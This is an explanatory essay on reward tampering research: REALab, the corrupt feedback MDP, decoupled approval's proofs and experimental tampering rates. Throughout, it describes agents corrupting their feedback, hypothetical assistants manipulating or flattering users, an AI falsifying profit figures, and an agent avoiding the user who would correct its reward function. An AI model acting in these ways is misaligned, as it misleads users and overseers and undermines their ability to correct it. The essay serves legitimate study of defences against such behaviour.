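# What toy tampering environments can and cannot establish about advanced agents

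## Tampering, and how a test world for it is built

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trial and error from feedback that scores its behaviour. The program tampers when it interferes with the process that produces or carries this feedback, so that the feedback no longer reflects what the designer intended. Researchers study tampering in toy environments, small simulated worlds that show one problem in isolation. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the best-developed of these, a 3D world in which learning programs can move the objects that hold their feedback. Programs trained there by standard methods tampered, while those trained by a method called decoupled approval mostly did not. All of them were small neural networks that steered a figure around a virtual room to pick up apples,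 and it is an open question how much their behaviour reveals about far more capable systems.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of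 an office robot that collects empty cans. Depending on its charge, the robot can search, wait for someone to bring a can, or drive back to recharge. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, it gives a probability to every available action. A good policy is one that collects a lot of reward over time, and designers usually count distant rewards for less than near ones. This is discounting. The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the expected value of the return,

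$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. With $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent myopic. Decoupled approval trains agents in exactly this short-sighted way.

Training changes the policy based on the rewards the agent receives. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more probable. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state, corrects the estimate after every reward, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the estimates. In both methods, the designer's intentions affect training only through the reward the agent receives.

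### The secure-feedback assumption

The textbook treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the same robot or animal. The reward defines the task, so it must be "beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". Kumar and colleagues call this the secure-feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always equals the true reward.

The assumption that an agent cannot tamper with its reward is built into ordinary simulators. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the agent pushes a cart left or right, the physics code works out whether the pole has fallen, and another part of the program turns the result into a reward and passes it directly to the learning algorithm. Nothing the cart does can change how the reward is computed or delivered. In such a world, an agent with a strong tendency to seize control of its reward would look the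 same as an agent with none, so a clean record in ordinary simulators is no evidence that an agent design is free of the problem. Mistakes in the code can make tampering possible, though. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could potentially use it to raise the score directly.

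Outside simulators, engineers sometimes make the assumption hold. For example, a robot's work area is often physically separate from the computers that calculate its rewards. The assumption is much harder to guarantee when the feedback comes from a person the agent must interact with.

Kumar and colleagues' running example is an automated personal assistant that should be useful to its user. An obvious design occasionally asks the user to rate their satisfaction and trains the assistant to raise that rating. The assistant can do this by helping the user, but also by changing them. If it steers the user towards addictive games, their preferences become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so they give higher ratings, even though they might have objected at the outset. Persuading the user to distrust sources that criticise the assistant would also raise ratings. It is uncertain how strongly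 software can shape people in this way. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues in which recommendation algorithms altered how much people reported enjoying films and jokes, but they also note that most large experiments on political polarisation found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

An AI can also tamper without exploiting a human. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, an AI runs a trading firm and holds assets that are hard to value. It finds small changes to the function that computes net profit, which make the books show a million dollars for assets that would sell for ten dollars. Regular sales would expose the error, but they are costly, so the firm loses a great deal before anyone notices.

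Whether a system tampers depends on its abilities and on what its training rewards. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A tampering incentive is a tendency of the learning algorithm to push the agent towards tampering, and it can be present in a system still too weak to act on it. Test worlds are therefore built to make tampering easy, so that even a weak agent can reveal the incentive.

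### Tampering and reward gaming

An agent can also earn undeserved reward without interfering with the feedback process, by scoring well on a badly specified objective. This is called reward gaming. For example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The game awarded points exactly as its rules prescribed, but points were a poor stand-in for racing well.

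Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering with two assumptions. Feedback is accurate if what the supervisor supplies represents what the designer wants, and it is secure if it reaches the agent unaltered. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback. REALab assumes accuracy in order to study security alone. The two problems need different remedies. A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behavior, but even a perfect rule doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the score.

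Both faults can occur in one system. Suppose an AI manages an economy and its reward is an aggregate of unemployment, inflation, GDP and similar indicators. If it sacrifices something valuable that the indicators omit, it is gaming the reward. If it influences the survey techniques so that only reported unemployment falls, it is tampering. It is not always clear what counts as tampering. When the personal assistant enlarges the text on the user's screen, it is giving ordinary help, but the larger text may also push part of the satisfaction survey out of view. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is hard to define precisely, even where intuitions about single cases are clear.

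The vocabulary has shifted, so older papers are easy to misread. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 definition of reward tampering excludes gaming but includes interference with either the reward function or the information it receives. Researchers working on language models commonly use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

To study tampering mathematically, Kumar and colleagues extended the MDP into the corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP), which adds a function that may alter the feedback before it reaches the agent.

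1. The environment is in a state $S_t$. For the personal assistant, the state includes the user, opinions and moods and all.
2. The agent takes an action $A_t$, such as sending a message, and submits a query $K_t$, which is whatever it asks the supervisor about. In standard reinforcement learning the query is simply the action that the agent takes.
3. The supervisor responds with the true feedback, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. The feedback function $\delta$ stands for the designer's chosen scheme, which could be a satisfaction score or a demonstration of the right action.
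4. The action carries the environment into its next state, $S_{t+1}$.
5. The corruption function $c$ converts the true feedback into the observed feedback, $\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$. The agent learns from this and never sees $D_{t+1}$.

The true reward, $r(S_t, A_t)$, measures success at the intended task. It is not part of the sequence, and the agent does not observe it. Researchers add it up to evaluate the agent.

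The corruption function $c$ takes as input the state *after* the action. An action can therefore tamper with feedback, including the feedback on that same action, by changing the state. Suppose a helpful reply receives true feedback of 1. Pressing a button receives 0 but leads to a state where $c$ adds 10 to any feedback. The agent observes 1 for helping and 10 for pressing the button, so a standard algorithm will learn to press it. Each press produces a corruption of 10, the gap between observed and true feedback, and the agent does nothing useful. If $c$ passed all feedback through unchanged and the feedback were the true reward for the action taken, the model would reduce to an ordinary MDP.

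The model also has two designers. The environment designer fixes the task, the true reward and, in the bare formalism, the corruption function. The agent designer chooses the feedback function and the learning algorithm. An ordinary MDP uses the same reward to train the agent and to evaluate it, which is harmless as long as the training signal matches the true reward. Once the agent can influence the training signal, its performance has to be evaluated separately. This separate evaluation also allows a fair comparison between agents that learn from rewards, from demonstrations or from ratings of proposed actions.

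The designer of a simulation can easily obtain that grade, because they wrote the true reward function and can measure how far the observed feedback departs from the true feedback. In the personal assistant's case, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they held before any manipulation, which no instrument measures. Even in a simulation, Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to separate an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback mechanism in working order, for instance by bumping into the mechanism during random exploration. They therefore recommend comparing an agent's corruption and task performance with those of a baseline design.

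REALab implements the corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP) in a simulated physical world. It has no reward channel. Feedback is stored in registers, which are objects whose positions encode its value. The agent can move these objects, so the simulated physics determines the corruption function.

These ideas developed over about a decade. In 2011 Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that any reinforcement-learning agent would be vulnerable to it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced the corrupt reward MDP, in which a function that depends on the state maps true reward to observed reward. This became the first half of the later formalism. The paper counted both the boat in the lagoon and an agent that hijacks its reward channel as cases of corruption. Later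 that year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small two-dimensional worlds in which a hidden performance function grades an agent that sees only the reward. One world contains a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered. The paper classifies this as reward gaming, though by the 2021 definition it is tampering. REALab then replaced the grid with simulated physics, and the CFMDP replaced the single reward with queries and feedback of any kind.

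### From the test world to the world

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on experiments with people who use AI tools, adopts a common formulation of it as whether a causal relationship holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes change. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. The formulation applies easily to toy environments. The agents take the place of the persons, the simulated room is the setting, the training method is the treatment, and the amount of corruption is the outcome. Moving from REALab to an advanced agent working in the world changes all of these at once, except possibly the training method.

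In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent empirical studies and found none with high external validity. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a test with high external validity for the most dangerous properties, because such a test would have to come too close to the danger.

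One inference from toy tampering environments to advanced agents is that because small agents tampered in the toy world, capable agents will tamper in the real one. Its supporters reason that capability removes obstacles to tampering. Kumar and colleagues expect a more capable agent to find ways of tampering more easily and to recognise more readily when using them is to its advantage, and Everitt and colleagues expect the problem to become increasingly common as agents improve. Leike and colleagues had already offered their gridworlds as "minimal safety checks", arguing that an algorithm which misbehaves in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. This reasoning assumes that capable systems will learn in broadly the same way as the small ones, and that the toy world did not make tampering unusually attractive.

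The other inference is about safety, that a method which removed tampering in the toy environment will also remove it in a more advanced agent. Uesato and colleagues report that agents trained by decoupled approval, which learn from ratings of an action drawn independently of the one they carry out, avoided tampering in REALab and still performed well at the task. This inference is harder to support, because it must cover every form of tampering open to a more capable agent, including forms that no register can represent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this when they call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". A unit test, in software, is a small automatic check on one component, so failing it is a reason to stop, but passing it leaves most of the product unchecked. Uesato and colleagues also prove that, for one class of corruption functions, their method gives the agent no incentive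 to tamper. The proof still holds for more capable agents, provided that the corruption they can cause stays within that class.

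## What the mathematics proves, and on what assumptions

### The delusion box

An early formal argument that reward maximisers will tamper assumes an agent with unlimited computing power. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this agent on AIXI, a theoretical design for an optimal learner. The agent assigns a probability to every computable world that fits its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but Ring and Orseau use it because only an incomputable agent can be certain of finding the best strategy, which makes it useful for reasoning about the limits of real agents.

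A delusion box sits between the agent and its surroundings. All the agent's observations, including its reward, pass through the box, and with each action the agent can send the box a program that alters them. At the start the box changes nothing. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step gets the maximum possible reward.

The agent has to discover that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this after exploring for a while, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because it pays 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes that the agent would earn full reward in any world without a box. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when

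$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If the agent expects an honest reward of 0.5, it has to be 67% sure that the box exists. At 0.9 it has to be 91% sure. The threshold stays below certainty as long as the honest reward is less than the maximum, so enough evidence that the box exists will always change the agent's choice.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will also use the box to fake them, and an agent that tries to predict its observations will program the box to make them predictable. Of the four designs that Ring and Orseau compare, only the agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the environment from it. They present most of these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs.

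*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof of a recent version of the argument. It assumes that every state offers a manipulating action that always yields the maximum observed reward of 1, and that honest actions yield an average reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Manipulation then yields at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more reward on average than any honest action. This holds at any discount rate, so making the agent short-sighted does not help by itself. If manipulation is hard to reach or sometimes fails, the conclusion no longer follows automatically. Like the earlier version of the argument, this one also describes the optimal policy, and a real training process may never find it.

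One response is to define the agent's goal over its model of the world, so that it gains nothing by faking an observation. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Hibbard in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends it but acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model. An agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and colleagues also require that the reward function interpret the agent's model correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

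### Why no agent can cope with arbitrary corruption

In 2017 Everitt and colleagues showed that designing an agent to treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward doesn't work in general. They measured an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the optimal policy for the world it is in. If the true reward and the corruption can each be any function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

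The proof takes each world with true rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs it with a second world, where every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$. It adjusts the second world's corruption function so that the observed rewards are the same in both. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in them. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

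Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that this reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but it could be that the reward for cakes is corrupt and the shower really is good. Without further information, the robot cannot tell which reward is corrupt.

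This result is unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Any guarantee against tampering therefore has to restrict the corruption somehow, and mild restrictions are not enough. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They could still construct worlds, with as few as two corrupt states, where a standard agent and an agent designed to maximise its best estimate of the true reward both lose nearly all the reward they could have earned. Both agents settle in a state that looks best but has the lowest true reward. If $n$ states are potentially corrupt, the long-run regret is $1 - 1/n$ per step, or 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 when there are a hundred.

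A standard agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state inflates its own reward, nothing the agent observes elsewhere will contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about states other than its current one. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and in both the agent receives the same report that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. The report could be false only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can trust it. A standard agent would observe 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and could not rule out that both states are worth 0 or that both are worth 1. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from one known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, because most of those reports will then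 be right.

### Removing the reason to tamper

Some designs leave tampering possible but remove the agent's reason for it. One is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a future in which the function gives more reward. But if the agent anticipates how a changed reward function would alter its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current function, even from legitimate correction. In a gridworld where the initial function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks instead of diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct the mistake, and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user or to tamper, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.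 This guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores only the state of the world. It also leaves the function's inputs unprotected, so the agent may still gain by feeding it false information.

Decoupled approval requires a smaller change to ordinary training. It starts from approval feedback, in which a supervisor takes an action's long-term consequences into account when rating it. The agent optimises myopically, maximising only the approval for its present step. *MONA*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence future rewards, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. It can still gain by manipulating the approval of its present action, for example by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well.

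Decoupling is aimed at this remaining incentive. Where the 2017 proposal gave feedback on randomly chosen states, Uesato and colleagues keep to the agent's current state and give feedback on a different action. Their policy-gradient version, DA-PG, repeats four steps:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$ and carries it out. Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters.
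2. It independently draws a query action $k$ from the same policy and asks the approver to rate it. The true approval is $\delta(s, k)$.
3. The action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, and the agent observes the possibly corrupted approval $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$.
4. The algorithm adds $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ to the parameters, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. This makes the queried action more probable when the observed approval is high.

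Setting $k = a$ would turn this into ordinary policy-gradient training on approval. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls decoupling "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback" (feedback on individual steps instead of results), because the outcome of the action cannot directly affect the rating. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) interprets decoupling causally, as training an agent on only some of the paths by which its action affects its feedback.

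### Why the corruption cancels

The proof restricts corruption to a simple kind. Under additive query-independent corruption, each state has a fixed offset $c_{s'}$ that is added to the approval, whichever action the approver is rating:

$$\tilde d = \delta(s, k) + c_{s'}.$$

The button in the earlier example, which adds 10 to any feedback, fits this description because the bonus depends on the agent's action but not on its query.

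Uesato and colleagues substitute this into the update and take the average over the agent's random choices. The result has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first part is the update that the agent would receive in a world without corruption. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the action $a$ and the gradient depends on the query $k$. Since the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The second of these factors is always zero:

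$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so a bonus that favours every action equally does not change the policy. The corruption term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is. In ordinary training the query is the action itself, so the agent observes the bonus when it is learning about the action that caused it. The average of the product then no longer splits into two separate averages, and the corruption term remains.

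For this to work, the approver only has to rate actions on their merits; it does not need to recognise tampering. However, the corruption cancels only on average. Individual updates still contain it, which makes training noisier.

Uesato and colleagues also prove that in DA-QL, a version of their method based on Q-learning, the difference between the learned values of any two actions converges to the difference in their true approval. The values may be inflated, but the agent ranks the actions correctly.

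### A worked example

The smallest test world in the paper uses the same numbers as the button example. The honest action has a true approval of 1 and the tampering action has 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent observes in that step. Under ordinary approval training, the agent therefore observes 1 for the honest action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupling, the agent asks for a rating of an action drawn independently of the one it takes. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, corruption adds an average of $10p$ to the approval of either action. The agent therefore observes an average approval of $1 + 10p$ when it asks about the honest action and $10p$ when it asks about tampering. The honest action's average is higher by exactly 1, whether $p$ is 0 or close to 1.

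That lead depends on the corruption raising the feedback for both queries equally. Uesato and colleagues point out that it need not, because some actions may be self-aggrandizing, meaning they raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about themselves. For example, a personal assistant might flatter its user. If this puts the user in a good mood, they may rate every proposed action more generously, which is close to the kind of corruption that cancels. If it also persuades them that flattery is good for them, it raises the ratings of flattery in particular.

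This can defeat decoupling in the same numerical example. If tampering adds 10 only to the approval of queries about tampering, the honest query averages 1 and the tampering query averages $10p$, so tampering gets the higher average once $p$ exceeds 0.1. This threshold comes from arithmetic on the example and does not appear in the paper by Uesato and colleagues. The table gives the average observed approval for the honest action, then for the tampering action.

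| Probability of tampering | Ordinary approval training | Decoupled, bonus for every query | Decoupled, bonus for tampering queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 against 10 | 1.5 against 0.5 | 1 against 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 against 10 | 3 against 2 | 1 against 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 against 10 | 10 against 9 | 1 against 9 |

In the last column, the result of training depends on where the agent starts. The average update makes tampering rarer below the threshold and more common above it, and as tampering becomes more common, tampering's advantage grows further. An agent that starts by choosing at random, with $p = 0.5$, is well above the threshold. The threshold equals the difference in true approval divided by the size of the corruption, so if tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.001.

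Decoupling still helps in this case, since ordinary training favours tampering at every value of $p$. Uesato and colleagues suspect that guarantees may still hold with high probability when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. They also consider their original assumption too strong for many real settings.

### Confounding, and tests on random worlds

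Even when the corruption is of the right kind, a small change to the algorithm can bring back the tampering incentive. Uesato and colleagues show this with DA-QL in the same two-action world. DA-QL divides the size of each update by the probability of the query, an importance-sampling correction that gives rarely queried actions larger updates. When they removed the correction, the agent usually learned to tamper, even though it still drew its actions and queries independently at every step.

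The cause is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together, here the agent's changing policy. While the policy favours tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so the estimated value of tampering rises towards 10. Its occasional queries about honesty also receive the bonus, so the estimate for honesty slowly rises until it exceeds the estimate for tampering. The agent then switches to acting honestly and asking about honesty. The bonus disappears, the agent observes ratings of 1, and the estimate for honesty falls sharply. Because the agent now rarely asks about tampering, that estimate stays high, and the agent soon returns to tampering. With the correction, the few queries about tampering made while the agent acts honestly are weighted heavily enough to bring that estimate down too.

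Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the estimates favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps. This happened in 98% of runs with the full DA-QL algorithm, 15% without the correction, and 0% without decoupling. For policy gradients, it happened in 95% of runs with decoupling and 0% without it. The failures of decoupled policy gradients came from starting points where the agent hardly ever tried the honest action.

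The 15% figure also partly reflects the starting points. If the initial estimates make tampering unlikely, DA-QL can learn the honest action even without the correction, because the agent rarely observes the bonus. But ordinary approval training failed from the same favourable start. Safeguards that make tampering rare early in training, even if imperfect, could therefore be useful alongside decoupling.

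A single hand-built world might suit the method unusually well, so Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 worlds, each with 10 states, 4 actions, and random rewards and transition probabilities. They scaled the corruption to be larger than the rewards. The approver was a Q-learning agent trained in the same world without corruption. An agent succeeded if its true return exceeded 80% of the approver's. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all 1,000 worlds, while ordinary approval training succeeded in 35% of them.

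These tests show that the cancellation works in practice with finite, noisy data and doesn't depend on one convenient layout. They reveal less about the assumptions, because every world was small enough for the agent to learn about each state separately, and every approver had trained on the true reward.

### What carries over to more capable agents

The cancellation argument assumes no limit on how clever the policy is or how large a corruption it can cause. Everitt and colleagues similarly describe their designs as robust to "arbitrary increases in agent capability" as far as reward tampering is concerned. Greater capability can still undermine a guarantee by making its assumptions false.

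Decoupled approval assumes that the approver understands the environment well enough that choosing the most approved action at each step also produces the best long-term result. If the approver mistakenly prefers a harmful action, the agent will learn to take that action despite the decoupling. Capable agents make the approver's job harder because they can propose actions whose consequences people cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent that learns only from an approver's foresight would probably miss such moves and perform worse as a result. Decoupling also makes approval harder because the approver must often judge an action that the agent never carries out.

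The proof also needs the corruption to be additive and independent of the query. A weak agent that knocks over a scoring device may well satisfy this. An agent that can persuade people could change what they think of one kind of action while leaving their other judgements alone. The worked example suggests that such an agent would also be harder to contain because a larger bonus lowers the probability at which tampering becomes the better choice. The formal model assumes that the agent can corrupt only the feedback, so the proof would not apply to an agent that could rewrite the training code. It also would not apply if the agent could see the query before choosing its action, because the action and the query would no longer be independent.

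The convergence guarantee for DA-QL covers tabular learning, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every action in every state. It assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent keeps returning to each of them indefinitely. Neural networks share parameters across states, so an update in one situation changes behaviour in others, including ones that never came up in training. The cancellation still holds for a neural-network policy, but it guarantees only that the average update at each step matches the uncorrupted one, not that training will end in a good policy. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could acquire a tendency to tamper through generalisation, even if well-designed checks prevent tampering during training.

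All of these results concern what training rewards, and a trained system may have other reasons to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Africa and Ting raise the related concern that a model that understands its own situation might inflate its evaluations of itself to influence whether its developers deploy it, even if those evaluations do not affect its reward.

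## The REALab experiment: what small agents did

In REALab, an agent has to cause corruption physically, by pushing, carrying or throwing objects in a 3D room that it sees in first person, whereas in the randomly generated worlds corruption was a number attached to each state. Uesato and colleagues trained agents in REALab to find out whether tampering is a practical problem for deep reinforcement learning, whether decoupled approval solves it, and how well each kind of agent does its task. As far as they knew, nobody had studied tampering incentives in neural-network agents experimentally before.

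The experiment also goes beyond their proofs, because the assumption of additive query-independent corruption does not hold in the REALab environments they used.

### Registers and the Unlock Door task

Each register in these experiments consists of two blocks, the base and the offset block, and the distance between them encodes a number. At each step, the feedback function writes its output to the feedback register, and the agent learns from the number it observes there. If the agent hasn't moved the blocks, it observes the number the function wrote, apart from slight noise in the physics simulation. If it has moved a block, it observes the number encoded by the new distance, and its learning algorithm treats this as genuine feedback.

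Moving the offset block corrupts the feedback for the next step only, while moving the base block corrupts it for the rest of the episode. This would make sense if writing a new value repositions the offset block but not the base. A single well-aimed throw of the base can therefore inflate all later feedback. Decoupled agents also send their queries through a register, so they could in principle corrupt the queries as well as the feedback.

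In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent has a limited time to collect apples. Small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies in another room behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first, then fetch the large one.

Each new episode starts with the registers intact. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the work in his Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that many real situations have no such reset. Decoupling avoids reinforcing tampering, but an agent can still stumble on it while exploring. That is acceptable if each act of tampering does little harm, but an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function does the damage the first time. Shah thought this might be less of a problem for a superintelligent system that reasons about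 actions before trying them, because it might never try tampering if it had no incentive to.

### The agents and the measurements

The standard agent uses R2D2, a deep Q-learning algorithm whose network has a memory of earlier steps. The true reward function writes to the agent's register, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards it observes. The approval agents instead learn to maximise only the immediate rating from a trained network that stands in for a human supervisor. For the decoupled agents, the network rates a separate query action. Both kinds of approval agent have an R2D2 version and a version built on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained another agent that received the true rewards directly, without a register.

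Most agents trained for 8 hours, or about 100 million steps, with 80 copies gathering experience in parallel. The standard agent trained for 24 hours. Uesato and colleagues wanted to see where each algorithm eventually leads, so they froze the trained networks and measured their behaviour over 5,000 episodes. They averaged the results over two training runs with different random seeds.

An episode counts as tampering if the true and observed feedback differ by more than 10 at any point. This threshold equals the value of the large apple, so small nudges to the blocks don't count. Accidental collisions that shift a block far enough do count, and the agent with secure feedback gives a baseline for how often they happen. Its feedback did not pass through the registers, so it had nothing to gain from moving them, but it still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes.

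A more recent experiment illustrates why a count of tampering needs a baseline. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave agents in a small gridworld a free reset action that let them tamper with an internally generated reward. Only 4 of 20 training runs solved the task, compared with all 20 without the action. The agents also met a criterion, fixed in advance, for "wireheading-like" behaviour, which included pressing reset more than once in a typical episode. But late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing actions at random. The paper describes the reset-count part of the criterion as weak. The failure to learn is much clearer evidence of harm than the number of presses.

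### Results and behaviour

The return in the table is the true reward per episode, whatever feedback the agent trained on.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no importance-sampling correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
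| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent tampers by moving a single block to where it wants it, and as a result collects very little fruit. Its true return is 1.0, the value of one small apple per episode. Its observed return, which the learning algorithm maximizes, is inflated to roughly 300 times the scale of the secure setup.

The agent also did poorly in the 22% of episodes without tampering. Even if it earned nothing when it tampered, an overall average of 1.0 means it averaged at most about 4.5 in the other episodes, less than half the value of the large apple. It may have tried to tamper in those episodes too and failed to push the discrepancy past 10.

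Uesato and colleagues found that the approval agents mostly gather apples and tamper only when a register lies along their route. In one episode, an agent collects apples until it finds a register, throws it to obtain high observed feedback, and then returns to the task. Myopic optimisation explains this pattern because it removes the reason to travel to a distant register but not the reason to use one within reach.

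This opportunistic tampering hardly affected the policy-gradient agent's score, which was 13.4, compared with 13.7 for its decoupled counterpart. Uesato and colleagues say that the decoupled agents achieved higher returns, but for policy gradients the difference is too small to mean much, since returns varied by up to 1 between seeds. A designer who looked only at the number of apples collected would not suspect that one of these agents tampered three times as often as the other. For Q-learning the difference in return is larger, at 11.9 for the decoupled agent and 9.5 for the non-decoupled one.

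The decoupled agents ignored the registers and did the task. The policy-gradient version tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent with secure feedback, and Shah concluded that it tampers only "accidentally". This is about the best the method could do, because the approver in this task neither rewards nor penalises tampering as such, so an agent has no reason to avoid the blocks.

Decoupled Q-learning tampered in 12% of episodes, twice the baseline. Shah thought the excess could be noise. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction, which their convergence proof relies on, may work less well when a neural network estimates the values. They report that tampering rates differed by less than 3% between seeds for all but the standard agents. This makes noise a less likely explanation for a gap of 6 percentage points, but two runs are too few to rule it out.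 The agent without the correction tampered in 19% of episodes, which places it between approval and full decoupling, as the theory would predict.

### What each comparison isolates

An approval agent and its decoupled counterpart share the algorithm, the approver and the short horizon. They differ only in whether the approver evaluates the action taken or one drawn independently, so comparing them isolates the effect of decoupling. Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% for policy gradients and from 26% to 12% for Q-learning. If 6% is the accident rate, decoupling removed all of the tampering above that rate for policy gradients and 14 of the 20 percentage points above it for Q-learning.

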